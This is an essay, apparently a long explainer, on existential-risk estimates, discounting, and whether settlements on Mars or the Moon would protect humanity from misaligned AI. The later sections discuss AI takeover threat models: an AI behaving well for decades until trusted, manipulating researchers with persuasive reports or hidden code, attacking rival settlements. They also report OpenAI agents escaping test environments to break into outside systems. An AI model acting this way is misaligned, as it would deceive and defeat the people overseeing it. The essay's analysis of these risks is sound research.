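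The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its own power, and Ord hopes that civilisation will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds too little detail in these hopes to explain such a large fall in risk. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people. A world government would therefore have less than seven times as many people to care about as either government has now, and less than seven times as much reason to invest in existential safety. A more patient government might put future generations first, but its voters could reject it.

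Thorstad takes Aschenbrenner's economic argument, that richer societies will buy more safety, more seriously. His main complaint is that the 2020 version makes consumption the source of danger, when pessimists worry mostly about technologies such as AI and engineered disease. Aschenbrenner's later paper with Trammell includes models in which technology itself creates the hazard, so this complaint applies mainly to the early version. Thorstad's objection that safety research can be dangerous still applies to both. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. A comment on the EA Forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that Aschenbrenner's result depends mainly on safety research reducing risk fast enough, which nobody has shown it would do.

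Settling other planets is another proposed way out of the time of perils, but Thorstad doubts that it could help soon enough against AI or engineered disease.

#### A superintelligence that keeps the peace

AI might itself end the dangerous period, because a single superintelligence in control of civilisation could manage the other existential risks, as Bostrom suggested in 2014. It could detect engineered diseases early, stop wars and test new inventions before anyone used them. If most of the danger lies in launching the superintelligence, a successful launch could end the dangerous period within decades and keep risk low afterwards. This may be the strongest argument for the time of perils hypothesis, at least for people who expect superintelligence soon. Thorstad mentions it in a footnote and sets it aside as too complicated for his paper.

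But the later risk would include failure of the system itself. It would have to keep its goals sound through every change to its own design, for tens of thousands of years. The aligned but uncorrectable AI in Growiec and Prettner's decision tree fails in this way. If the chance of such a failure were 1% a century, the gain in the example would be 2v instead of 20v. A system strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also enforce Ord's "world in chains". Having several rival superintelligences would avoid giving all that power to one, but they might fight each other or invent dangerous things faster.

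#### How much a small chance is worth

The time of perils hypothesis can dominate the calculation even if we think it is unlikely. Suppose someone gives it a 10% chance and otherwise expects a constant 20% risk. The expected gain from the same reduction is about 2.1v, nearly all of it from the possibility that the hypothesis is true. A 1% chance that later risk falls to one in a million per century would contribute about 200v.

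Beckstead argues that it is overconfident to put humanity's chance of surviving a billion years below 1%. Sittler replies that this would mean surviving ten million centuries in a row, which makes a very low probability look less overconfident. Neither argument settles the probability, and a small disagreement about it can change the final estimate by a factor of hundreds because the stakes are so large. People who distrust gambles on tiny chances of enormous benefits will also distrust this one.

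### Putting a price on a safer century

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, published in the journal *Risks* in 2025, attempts to put a monetary value on safety. Its three authors, applied economists in Taiwan, suppose that humanity halves every existential risk that people cause or help to cause, including AI, from 2026 to 2125, and that the yearly risk then returns to its old level.

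The economists assume that humanity could last another 1.6 million years, because our relative *Homo erectus* survived for about 1.8 million and we have existed for 0.2 million. They hold the population at about 8.4 billion, value each year of life at one year's average world income, and don't discount future years. They take the risk from published guesses, which work out at about 7% to 77% a century. Some of these guesses are doubtful. For example, the economists treat the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% for this century as a chance of extinction, while Thorstad describes it as a chance of civilisational collapse.

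Halving the risk adds between 35 and 49 years to humanity's expected survival, or 296 to 412 billion years of life. The paper gives two incompatible ranges for the value of those years, $1,315–1,831 trillion and $3,582–4,988 trillion. Multiplying the years of life by the income it cites, $13,138 per person, gives about $3,900–5,400 trillion, which is closer to the higher range.

Thorstad's formula predicts nearly the same gain. Halving one century's risk should be worth 50 years, whatever the risk is. The economists' figures are a little lower because they spread the danger over the century instead of treating it as one event. To their surprise, shortening the horizon from 1.6 million years to 10,000 hardly changed the result. But even at a risk of 7% a century, humanity would have less than a one in a thousand chance of lasting 10,000 years, so the years after that add almost nothing.

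The estimate is large but not astronomical. Spread over the hundred years of effort, it equals roughly 35% to 49% of world income each year. This is the value of halving the risk, but the paper doesn't identify a policy that would do so or estimate what one would cost.

#### Sensitivity to discounting

The economists wanted to test ordinary discount rates of 1%, 2% and 7%, but any rate above 0.0001% a year produced negative benefits at some levels of risk, so they tested only lower rates. A lower risk of extinction can't reduce the discounted total of good years, so the negative figures come from the method. The economists blame the very long horizon and the way they adjust the probabilities so that extinction always happens within it.

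A simpler calculation avoids the problem. It multiplies each year's chance of survival by that year's discount weight, adds up the results with and without halving the risk, and takes the difference between the two totals. The table gives the gain in years of present world income for the lowest and highest published guesses.

| Discount rate | Risk of 7% a century | Risk of 77% a century |
|---|---|---|
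| None | 49 years | 35 years |
| 1% a year | 2.1 years | 14 years |
| 3% a year | 0.4 years | 4.3 years |

Discounting reduces the gain in every case. It also reverses the effect of assuming a higher risk. Without discounting, a higher risk lowers the gain, because most of the gain comes from the years after 2125 and humanity is less likely to reach them. At a 3% discount rate, those years hardly count. The gain then comes from avoiding a catastrophe within the century, so it is larger when the risk is high.

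### Discounting and people who may never exist

Over long periods, even a low discount rate gives future people's welfare almost no weight. *The discount rate is not zero* gives the example of a million people living 1,500 years from now. At a rate of 1% a year, their combined welfare counts for less than a third as much as that of one person alive today.

Many philosophers think a benefit shouldn't matter less merely because it comes later, but they can still discount it for the chance that nobody will be there to receive it. Thorstad suggests that critics of longtermism, the view that our most important effects are on the far future, could use high existential risk to justify much of the discounting they now base on pure impatience. A 20% risk per century is equivalent to a discount rate of only 0.22% a year, but it reduces a benefit 1,500 years away to about 3.5% of its weight. *Extinction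 risk and longtermism* agrees that both economists and philosophers treat extinction risk as a reason to discount, but argues that it doesn't defeat longtermism. Discounting for extinction risk and also including it in the survival probability would count the same risk twice.

A person-affecting view excludes most of the future without any discounting. If 8 billion people have 40 years left on average, reducing an immediate risk of extinction from 20% to 18% saves 6.4 billion years of life in expectation. That figure is the same whether humanity would then last another century or another million years, so it doesn't depend on the time of perils hypothesis. The expected benefit to living people also rises with the risk, and a government could justify a lot of safety spending by that benefit alone.

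People who count future lives can also have reason to care about disasters short of extinction. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* compares a policymaker who counts only current lives with a longtermist who counts current and future ones. If a disaster kills a quarter of the population, the policymaker loses a quarter of what they value. The longtermist loses a much smaller share if the population soon recovers, but the same share if it stays a quarter smaller forever. Parfit's comparison also depends on whether the population recovers. If the survivors of his 99% war never grew in number, that war would also prevent most future lives.

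### Would the future be good?

All these calculations give future centuries a positive value. Sittler makes this assumption explicit. To value the future, he multiplies the chance of surviving to each point in time by the number of beings alive then and the average value of their lives, and adds up the results. If that average is negative, a longer and more populous future is worse. He cites Althaus and Gloor, who warned in 2016 that continued human development could produce suffering on an astronomical scale. They call such dangers "suffering risks", or s-risks.

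A small chance of a terrible future could be enough to make survival bad in expectation. Suppose survival has a 90% chance of leading to a good future and a 10% chance of leading to a terrible one. Survival is then good in expectation only if the terrible future is less than nine times as bad as the good one is good. People who think preventing agony matters much more than creating happiness may well believe the terrible future is worse than that.

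*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* considers cautious decision theories, which give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. These theories sometimes recommend hastening extinction. They could do so even when a good future is more likely than a bad one, because extinction rules out the worst futures along with the best.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they don't base it on extending present conditions into space. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals live in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living, and it is unclear whether wild animals' lives are good on balance. In a rough model, total welfare was positive when they weighted animals by their number of neurons, and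 negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their main argument on what future people will want. Those people will probably have powerful tools for reshaping the world. They may share our considered values or care about things that seem neutral to us, but they are unlikely to want exactly what we would hate, so their deliberate efforts should do more good than harm. The obvious weakness of this argument is that it doesn't cover harm nobody intends. Factory farming causes immense suffering although its purpose is only to produce cheap meat, and future societies might create vast numbers of conscious digital workers with as little concern. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think even slight concern for such minds could prevent much of this harm, but they accept that people whose ethics focus strongly on suffering could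 still reject expansion into space.

Keeping humanity alive also lets later generations decide whether to expand into space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give this option little weight as a reason to prevent extinction when we are unsure about the future. The generations most likely to hold back for moral reasons would probably have made space a decent place anyway, while cruel or indifferent rulers would go ahead. In their model, the value of the future ranges from about −0.9 to 0.9, and the option to stop adds only 0.07.

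If humans went extinct, something else might still settle space. Another species could develop technology after us, or aliens could spread into our region. An AI that had killed everyone could start spreading much sooner. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect any of these to share fewer of our values than our descendants would, so even someone who fears what humans would do in space has a reason to prefer humans to the alternatives. This reason is stronger when the threat is a misaligned AI than when it is a pandemic, because a pandemic that killed everyone would leave nothing on Earth able to reach the stars for perhaps hundreds of millions of years.

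## Whether settlements off Earth would protect against AI

Humanity can expect a very long future only if the risk of extinction falls and stays low. One proposed way to lower it is to build self-sustaining settlements on other worlds, meaning ones that could survive and maintain their technology without further supplies from Earth. A disaster confined to one planet would then not end humanity, and people from the surviving worlds could eventually resettle the ruined one.

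A settlement off Earth would protect against any disaster that stays on Earth, including one nobody has imagined. A vaccine, by comparison, protects against one disease, and a method of aligning AI may fail on a new kind of system. A reader commenting on Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an EA Forum post, thinks settlements would also protect people for longer than the alternatives, because political institutions can fall and bunkers on Earth all share one planet, while killing more people in more places is always harder.

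### From *Foundation* to Musk

In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, scholars settle a remote planet as a galactic empire declines, hoping to shorten the coming dark age from 30,000 years to 1,000. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Carl Sagan argued that any civilisation must eventually spread beyond its home planet to survive asteroid and comet impacts. Stephen Hawking warned in 2001 that too many accidents could befall life on a single planet.

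Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, says *Foundation* and the fall of Rome convinced him that people must spread beyond Earth, according to Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026). In a 2024 post reported in Slashdot's *Elon Musk*, he presented a city on Mars as general insurance, so that humanity would no longer depend on one planet. He has also cited specific threats. Digital Trends reports that he wanted a "seed of human civilization" elsewhere in case of a third world war. In 2017 he told Vanity Fair that people would need a "bolt-hole" if AI turned on them, according to Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017).

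A settlement could do more after a war than after an AI takeover. Once the fallout and cold had passed, settlers could return to Earth with tools, seeds and working knowledge, and there might be nobody left to stop them. Life.ru's *Запасной план для цивилизации* (2026) reports that Musk has also proposed stores of knowledge on the Moon and Mars. In the earlier cyclical example, people had a 90% chance of recovering from a collapse. If settlers could turn half of the failures into recoveries, that chance would rise to 95%, and half as much of the future would be lost in a collapse. After a takeover, however, the AI would still control Earth, so the settlement would have to survive alongside it indefinitely.

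### How much a second world adds

Common-cause risk is a danger that would strike every settlement together, so that having more of them gives no protection. Let c be the chance of such a disaster over some period, and let p be the chance that any one world fails for reasons of its own. With n worlds, humanity dies out if the common disaster happens, or if it doesn't and every world fails separately. The chance of losing them all is therefore

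c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

Suppose c and p are both 10%. A single world has a 19% chance of failing. With two worlds, the chance of losing both is 10.9%. A third world lowers the chance of losing them all only to about 10.1%, and no number of worlds can lower it below 10%. Most of the benefit comes from the first backup, and almost all the remaining risk comes from a catastrophe that strikes every world at once.

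The table shows how much the cause of the danger matters. In every row, a single world has a 20% chance of failing, but the share of that risk that comes from a cause common to all worlds varies. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Common-cause risk | One world | Two worlds | Five worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 20% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 20% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| 18% | 20% | 18.0% | 18.0% |

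If AI made up the whole common-cause risk in the last row, a second world would reduce the danger by only 2 percentage points, while halving the AI risk with everyone still on Earth would reduce it by almost 9. The top row has no common-cause risk to halve, and a second world would reduce the danger by 16 points.

Over longer periods, the benefit of a second world depends heavily on whether survivors can resettle one that is destroyed. If each world has an independent 10% chance of destruction per century, one world lasts ten centuries on average. Two worlds last about 15 centuries if nobody resettles the first to fall, but 100 if survivors always resettle it before the next century begins. Adding a 1% risk per century of an event that destroys every world at once reduces the 100 centuries to about 50. With that risk, even an unlimited number of worlds would last only 100 centuries on average.

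This arithmetic applies only if the settlement is self-sustaining. If people on Mars depended on Earth for medicines or computer chips, the loss of Earth would eventually kill them too, even if the disaster never reached them. A less independent settlement could still help with a temporary disaster. Another reader of Rendall's post points out that it would need only enough supplies to outlast a nuclear winter or an airborne pandemic, and a way to get people back to Earth.

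### Musk's quarantine

On 25 July 2026, Musk replied to a critic on X who had suggested that he hadn't considered how threats from Earth could reach Mars. "I have always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars," he wrote. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made a similar point to Musk, according to a story the investor Peter Thiel told in 2025 (UnHerd, 2025). Thiel said Musk went quiet when Hassabis told him that DeepMind's AI could follow him to Mars.

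Musk said that Mars's distance from Earth would make these dangers easier to survive. According to *Огромное расстояние до Марса = карантин от пандемии*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, he described the roughly six-month journey as a long quarantine against a deadly pandemic. He added that a signal from Earth takes about 4 to 20 minutes to arrive, so people might be able to stop a computer virus or an AI attack. He didn't claim that Mars would remove every risk, and he said the excitement of exploring space motivated him more than safety did.

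The quarantine argument is fairly convincing for disease. If each infected person passed an illness on after about a week, a six-month voyage to Mars would allow about 26 rounds of infection. An outbreak on the ship would either burn out or become obvious long before landing, and the settlers could refuse to let anyone out. Ships can make the journey efficiently only about every 26 months, so the settlers would often have much more than six months' notice of an outbreak on Earth. The quarantine would work less well against an infection that stays hidden for years, as HIV can, or one that survives on cargo. Someone designing a disease to kill everyone could choose those features.

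A settlement on the Moon would lack most of this protection. SpaceX now prioritises the Moon over Mars, and the trip takes about two days, according to Fortune (2026). Many infected passengers would arrive before they had any symptoms, so the settlers would have to impose a quarantine themselves. A signal from Earth would also reach them in little more than a second.

#### What a delay of 4 to 20 minutes would do

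The signal delay by itself gives no warning of an attack, because a warning travels no faster than the attack. If people on Earth noticed a hostile transmission five minutes after it left, their warning would reach Mars five minutes after the transmission did. Settlers would have time to prepare only if the AI attacked Earth first and people there managed to report it. An AI that planned ahead could attack both planets at once, or Mars first.

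The delay would make it harder to control an attack from a distance. Hackers often try something, see how the system responds and then try again. Each exchange between Earth and Mars would take 8 to 40 minutes, so an intrusion that needed 100 exchanges would take between 13 hours and nearly three days. The defenders might notice it in that time and disconnect the affected machines.

An attacker could avoid the delay by sending an AI agent that makes its own decisions once it arrives. A large program would take time to send. One terabyte, for example, would take about nine days over a link carrying 10 megabits a second. Settlers who monitored the link and could switch it off would have a better defence than the delay gives them. But they would first have to suspect an attack, and they would be reluctant to switch the link off if they relied on Earth for software updates and technical advice.

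Distance from Earth would not protect a settlement from AI that is already there. SpaceX's 2025 plan for its first Mars flights was to send five uncrewed ships carrying robots made by Tesla, another of Musk's companies, according to Scientific American. In August 2026 Musk proposed launching satellites from the Moon to adjust the sunlight reaching Earth, with onboard AI that would act without waiting for human instructions, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk says he knows how to save Earth* (2026). Truthdig's *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars* argues that SpaceX's whole aim of spreading consciousness depends on artificial minds. If that is right, AI would probably be in space before settlers arrived.

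A young settlement would have few workers and a lot of machinery to run, so it would have strong reasons to automate. If the same AI model ran the air supply on Mars and the power stations on Earth, a hidden fault or a bad goal could cause disaster in both places without either copy contacting the other. Settlers could reduce this danger by using different models or simple control systems without AI, but they would have to give up useful technology in a place where mistakes can quickly be fatal.

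An AI could also behave well for decades, until settlers trusted it, before acting against them. Journeys of six months and launch opportunities 26 months apart would be short delays by comparison.

An AI that could build spacecraft could attack a settlement without a radio link or settlers who trusted it. Machines travel through space more easily than people do, because they don't need air, food or a way home. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, observes that a civilisation of machines would be especially well adapted to exploring space, even on very long journeys. Because of the distance, the settlers might see a spacecraft approaching for months, but they would still need a way to stop it.

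### Which disasters would stay on one planet

Some risks fall between independent and common-cause. Rendall quotes a passage from *The Precipice* in which Ord describes disease, war, tyranny and permanently bad values as correlated across planets, so that trouble on one makes trouble on the others somewhat more likely. Ord considers a few risks almost completely correlated, including misaligned AI and vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of space that would destroy everything it reached.

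To allow for partial correlation, we can estimate the chance that each danger ends humanity on Earth, then multiply it by the chance that the settlement fails too. We do this in the table with invented numbers, treating the three dangers as mutually exclusive.

| Danger | Kills everyone on Earth | Settlement then fails too | Kills everyone everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile superintelligence | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
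| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| War | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| All three | 8% | | 4.9% |

The settlement reduces the total risk by 3.1 percentage points, but only half a point of that comes from protection against the superintelligence, even though it is the largest danger. Some of the other gains might count as protection against AI, since AI could help someone design the disease or start the war. If the settlement had an even chance of surviving the superintelligence, the total risk would fall to 2.9%. The settlement's value against AI therefore depends mainly on its chance of surviving the superintelligence, which nobody can measure in advance.

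#### Pandemics, wars and economic collapse

Distance would probably help most against an AI-designed pandemic, because a disease has to travel with people or cargo. The main exception is a disease that anyone on Mars with the right equipment could recreate from a genetic sequence sent by radio, so the settlement would need to control its laboratories as well as its spaceports.

War is harder to judge. Rendall cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney's warning that people scattered across the solar system could resemble the Polynesian islanders, but with hydrogen bombs. Rendall replies that powerful bombs matter less if nobody can deliver them, or if they take so long to arrive that the target can prepare. Distance also gives people less to fight over. He suggests that Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war because they have so little to do with each other.

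Deudney also expects that energy beams could cross the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross continents. A reader of Rendall's post cites an estimate that lasers are effective only within about one light second against a target that can react. Mars is hundreds of light seconds away, but a city there can't dodge, so it would need shields. A neutral settlement would probably survive a nuclear war on Earth, but one that belonged to a combatant might be a target.

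Settlers could also survive the collapse of an AI-run economy on Earth if their own economy ran on separate systems. They might then still have engineers and doctors, whom Earth had stopped training. But if they used the same AI as people on Earth, the collapse would put them in more immediate danger, because people on Earth would still have breathable air while they learned how to farm.

The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without an attack. Firms and governments on Mars would face the same pressure as those on Earth to replace people with cheaper and faster machines, and a shortage of workers would probably increase that pressure. A settlement whose founders had rejected this kind of automation might resist longer, but it would have to compete or trade with others that hadn't.

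#### A superintelligence that wants resources

A settlement would probably give little protection against a superintelligence. Such an AI could use more energy and material for almost any goal, so it would have reason to go to Mars even if nobody lived there. Any settlers would be in its way, and their small, sealed habitats would be easier to destroy than towns on Earth.

A commenter on Rendall's post doubts that every misaligned AI would hunt down the last humans. Some might have goals that concern only things on Earth. Another commenter compares a remote settlement to the isolated Sentinelese islanders in the Indian Ocean and asks why an AI would attack either. An AI that wanted to turn everything into computers, however, would eventually want to convert a colony on Pluto too.

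The comparison with the islanders also leaves out a motive for attack. An advanced settlement on Mars might build a rival superintelligence, which the islanders can't do. An AI that wanted to keep control would therefore have more reason to attack Mars than a remote island, even before it needed any of the planet's resources.

### Could settlement end the time of perils?

Thorstad doubts that settlement could reduce risk far enough, or soon enough, to end the time of perils. A second planet would help most against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which add very little to the total danger, and less against AI and engineered disease, which worry people most. *High risk, low reward* also points out that people who blame today's danger on new technology should expect later technology to be even more powerful. Settling other planets wouldn't stop anyone from inventing weapons that could reach from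 one planet to another.

A few settlements would be enough protection if the dangers to each were independent. Five worlds that each had a 20% chance of failing in a century would have only a 0.03% chance of all failing (top row of the first table). A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* points out that risk falls exponentially when people's chances of survival are independent, and adds that most of the remaining risk would come from correlated dangers. In Thorstad's model, safety work today would be worth about a tenth as much if the common-cause risk were 1% a century as it would be if that risk were 0.1%.

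Rendall replies to Thorstad that misaligned AI need not be a common-cause risk, meaning one that would hit every settlement. An AI can spread as information only if someone receives it. He expects that some settlers would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or specifically to preserve humanity, and would deliberately cut themselves off. Some information would still get through, as it did when people in twentieth-century dictatorships listened to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at tricking settlers into tuning in. But he thinks some settlements could keep the AI out, perhaps with superintelligent systems of their own.

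Only a few settlements would have to succeed. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of isolating themselves and surviving, the chance that at least one did would be about 89%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the result again depends on the settlements' chances being independent. If there were also a 50% chance that the AI could find and destroy every settlement, the chance that any survived would fall to about 45%.

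Readers of the post raised this possibility. One argued that an AI wouldn't need a receiver, because sending an automated weapon is far easier than sending a human colony. Spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answered that an aggressor would need strange motives to attack a settlement that wanted no contact, and that defenders who saw the weapon coming would probably have the advantage. He based the second point partly on research into wars on Earth, since most scholars who compare attack with defence think defence is usually easier.

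That research describes conflicts between human armies, often with similar technology. A superintelligence that controlled Earth's industry could send far more machines than a small colony could stop, and it could keep trying. His point about motives is stronger, but it applies only to an AI with little use for the settlement's planet and no fear of a future rival.

Rendall also suggests that some settlements might give up modern technology, or fall back to Neolithic conditions after a disaster, and still survive for a long time. They could do so only on a planet where people can breathe and farm outdoors. Settlers on Mars would lose their air and water without modern technology. Another reader objected that people on almost any other world would need technology at least as good as ours, which leaves fewer ways to stay beyond an AI's reach. Rendall accepts that a settlement without modern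 technology could not defend itself.

Settlers who keep their technology have to decide whether to build superintelligence. They might be unable to resist an AI from Earth without it, but building it would expose them to the same danger that some of them had left Earth to escape. That danger would at least be separate for each settlement, so having more settlements would make it less likely that all of them were lost.

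Rendall concludes only that Thorstad hasn't ruled out a very long future, especially since Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Rendall doesn't conclude that people should settle space, and he accepts that expansion could create worse risks than the ones it removed, or a great deal of suffering. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to another critic of expansion, Phil Torres, is more confident. It warns that taking the sceptics too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

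### Using other worlds to test AI

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, asks why nobody has found signs of alien civilisations and proposes that AI may destroy most of them within 100 to 200 years of their becoming detectable, before they can spread to other planets. The absence of signals is weak evidence for this, because it would also fit a universe in which intelligent life rarely appears.

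Garrett argues that settling other worlds would provide more than redundancy. If an AI disaster destroyed one world, the others could survive and immediately learn from the failure. Researchers could also use remote outposts to study advanced AI under controlled conditions without putting everyone at risk.

Testing an AI off Earth would be safer than testing it on Earth only if the AI could neither leave nor influence anyone elsewhere. Software isolation has already failed with existing systems. Teslarati's *Elon Musk says he 'hopes AI is nice to us'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outpost with no network connection to Earth would have stopped that kind of escape, but so would a laboratory on Earth with no outside connection, at much lower cost.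 The extra distance matters mainly if the AI can take over the laboratory and start building machines.

Sending results back to researchers would also be risky, because any report from the outpost could contain persuasive arguments or hidden code written by the AI being tested. If researchers accepted only a simple answer, such as whether the AI had passed, it would have less room to manipulate them, but they would also learn less. A clever system might behave well until people released it on Earth, in which case the test would have led them to trust it too much. Even if the test ended in disaster, people elsewhere might learn little, because they might know only that the outpost had stopped answering, and not whether the cause was an AI, a disease or a broken air system.

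Garrett's worlds need to exchange detailed information, whereas Rendall's isolated settlements are safer without any. As a compromise, settlers could watch Earth through telescopes and refuse data, but they would then learn about an AI disaster without learning how to prevent one.

More test sites could also increase the total danger. Suppose each of five worlds builds its own advanced AI, and each AI has a 2% chance of escaping and killing everyone everywhere. The chance that at least one of them does is nearly 10%. A single shared test would keep the risk at 2%, but only if every world, including the companies and governments now racing each other on Earth, waited for the result before building anything similar.

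## Whether settlement could come in time, and what spreading further would do

A settlement can protect people from an AI disaster only if it can support itself before the disaster happens. Garrett doubts humanity will manage this. He notes that some predictions put AI that surpasses human intelligence only a few decades away, while building a self-sustaining civilisation on several planets may take many decades or even centuries.

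His explanation is largely physical. AI improves mainly through more data and computing power, and may eventually improve itself. Spacecraft engineers are limited by energy and materials, and nobody has solved the medical and political problems of living in space. Any civilisation would face the same physics, so he expects AI to come first everywhere.

### AI as a Great Filter

A Great Filter is an obstacle that stops almost all life from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space. If one exists, it could explain why astronomers have found no sign of anyone else. Garrett proposes that AI is the filter, and uses the Drake equation to check whether this fits the silence. The equation estimates N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that are sending out radio signals at any one time. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by terms for planets, life, intelligence and technology,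 and then by L, the number of years for which a civilisation transmits. He uses 0.1 for the astronomical terms combined and, optimistically, another 0.1 for the rest, so

N ≈ 0.01 × L.

If civilisations last 100 to 200 years, only one or two are transmitting at once, and we would probably never hear them. But he gets this range by assuming that AI destroys each civilisation after it starts transmitting and before it settles other planets, not by measuring how long civilisations last. Humans have used radio for more than a century, so we have already passed the lower figure.

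Other values fit the silence equally well. Biologists often prefer far lower odds for life and intelligence. If those terms came to one in a billion instead of 0.1, the galaxy would be empty most of the time even if civilisations lasted a billion years. We might also have missed longer-lived civilisations. With an L of 10,000 years there would be about 100 of them, and Garrett himself says that current radio telescopes see too little of the sky at once to be likely to find a handful.

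#### Would a surviving AI stay at home?

Garrett treats the absence of galaxy-wide civilisations as further evidence of a filter. But machines are well suited to space travel, so if AI often outlived its makers, some AIs should have spread across the galaxy by now. His explanation therefore works best if AI usually perishes too, for example in a nuclear war that automated weapons escalate.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates the energy and time needed to spread through the galaxy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could supply in hours. At that speed it could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Ivliev argues that once civilisations have space industry that AI can run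 and repair, sending out probes as backups takes so few resources and is so useful that at least one of them would do it. He doesn't discuss an AI that has outlived its makers, but his reasoning would apply to one with the goal of preserving itself or its work.

The astronomer Sergey Popov has argued that a rational AI might not expand into space, since people want to do so largely for prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that this depends on the AI's goals, and that a single AI that did expand could fill a large region. He also expects the probes to be small and quiet, so some could be nearby without our knowing. He still thinks the simplest explanation for why we have seen none is that no old civilisation within reach ever got to the stage of sending them.

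The silence of the galaxy is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will destroy us. But Garrett's comparison of AI with spaceflight doesn't depend on aliens, and we can check it against actual plans.

### What a self-sustaining settlement needs

Estimates of how many people a settlement needs vary enormously, because they assume different ways of life. The French researcher Jean-Marc Salotti calculated in 2020 that 110 people might be enough on Mars. He compared the hours of work needed for survival with the hours the settlers would have available. Musk has long spoken of a million people. Rodriguez's estimate that 100 to 1,000 survivors could repopulate Earth does not apply to Mars, since survivors on Earth would have air to breathe and would not need to keep a factory running.

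The larger number is more realistic for a settlement that must maintain modern technology. A few hundred people could operate an oxygen plant, but they could hardly include every specialist needed to make its pumps, sensors and computer chips, or to train the next generation. Automation could reduce the number of workers needed, but the settlers would then have to maintain the robots.

A settlement could make nearly all its own equipment and still be unable to survive without Earth. Suppose it makes 99% by weight but imports the chips that control its air supply, and keeps ten years' worth in store. If Earth stopped sending them, it would have about ten years to learn to make its own. Because chips weigh so little, the weight of a settlement's imports can understate how much it depends on Earth.

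Recycling has to be nearly perfect, or settlers must keep replacing what they lose. If each person used 10 kilograms of water a day and the system recovered 98% of it, a city of a million would still have to mine 73,000 tonnes of ice a year to replace the loss. Closed systems can also fail in unexpected ways. When eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2 in Arizona in 1991, the oxygen fell from about 21% of the air to below 15%, and the operators had to pump more in from outside, which nobody could do for a settlement on Mars.

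Ivliev writes that nobody has yet built a system in space that can copy or repair itself without supplies from Earth. He guesses that self-extending space industry is 50 to 200 years away, but says that nobody can predict the date with confidence.

### Where SpaceX's plans stand

Musk announced SpaceX's switch from Mars to the Moon in February 2026. He estimated that a city on the Moon could take less than ten years and one on Mars more than twenty, in a post reproduced in Gamereactor's *Everything you need to know about Musk's plan*. Rockets can leave for the Moon every ten days, so engineers can learn from failures much faster than they could on Mars. At the time, SpaceX was aiming for an uncrewed Moon landing in March 2027, according to NDTV's *Moon Before Mars*. RTTNews' *SpaceX Targets Moon And Mars Colonies With AI Robots And New Satellite* (2026) reports that in July Musk said cargo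 flights to Mars could begin within seven years and self-sustaining cities there could follow between 2045 and 2055.

All these plans rely on Starship, which first reached orbit in September 2026. On the next flight, in November, SpaceX caught the returning spacecraft at its launch site for the first time but lost the booster (Greenwood, 2026, *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*). Starship can't carry astronauts to the Moon without refuelling in orbit, and SpaceX still has to show that one Starship can refuel another there. A landing will take several refuelling flights, but the number is still unknown (Dinner, 2026, *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*).

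NASA and SpaceX expect Starship to land astronauts on the Moon by 2028, though analysts and engineers expect delays, according to Cyprus Mail's *SpaceX to attempt first Starship spacecraft recovery on land in 15th flight* (2026). Boston 25 News' *SpaceX aims for first double catch of Starship* reports that NASA may instead choose a Blue Origin lander for that mission. By the end of 2026, SpaceX had a rocket that could reach orbit and return, but no settlement and no proven way to supply one.

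If a city needed 100,000 tonnes of cargo, each landing delivered 100 tonnes and each landing took ten refuelling flights, SpaceX would have to launch 11,000 times. Musk expects weekly launches by the first half of 2027. At that rate, the launches would take more than 200 years, and at one a day they would take about 30. The cargo and refuelling figures are only illustrative, but the city would depend on either a huge increase in launches or factories that can build most of it on site.

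### Which would come first?

In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the date by which something close to transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving was 2042 when the question was about tasks and 2098 when it was about occupations. The first date is three years before Musk's earliest date for a self-sustaining city on Mars, while the second would leave much more time for settlement.

For each date, the table shows the chance that the settlement comes before transformative AI. As a simplification, it assumes a constant yearly chance of transformative AI from the end of 2026, set so that the cumulative chance reaches 50% in the year given. The last two settlement dates are illustrative.

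| Settlement becomes self-sustaining | AI at 50% by 2042 | AI at 50% by 2098 |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 44% | 83% |
| 2055 | 28% | 76% |
| 2100 | 4% | 49% |
| 2150 | 0.5% | 30% |

Garrett's argument is strong if the earlier AI date is right, and Musk's record of missed dates makes it stronger. But transformative AI could arrive without causing an immediate catastrophe. A settlement finished in 2055 would be too late to help if an AI took over in 2042, but it could still be useful if the danger built up slowly over the rest of the century.

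#### Would AI have to build the settlement?

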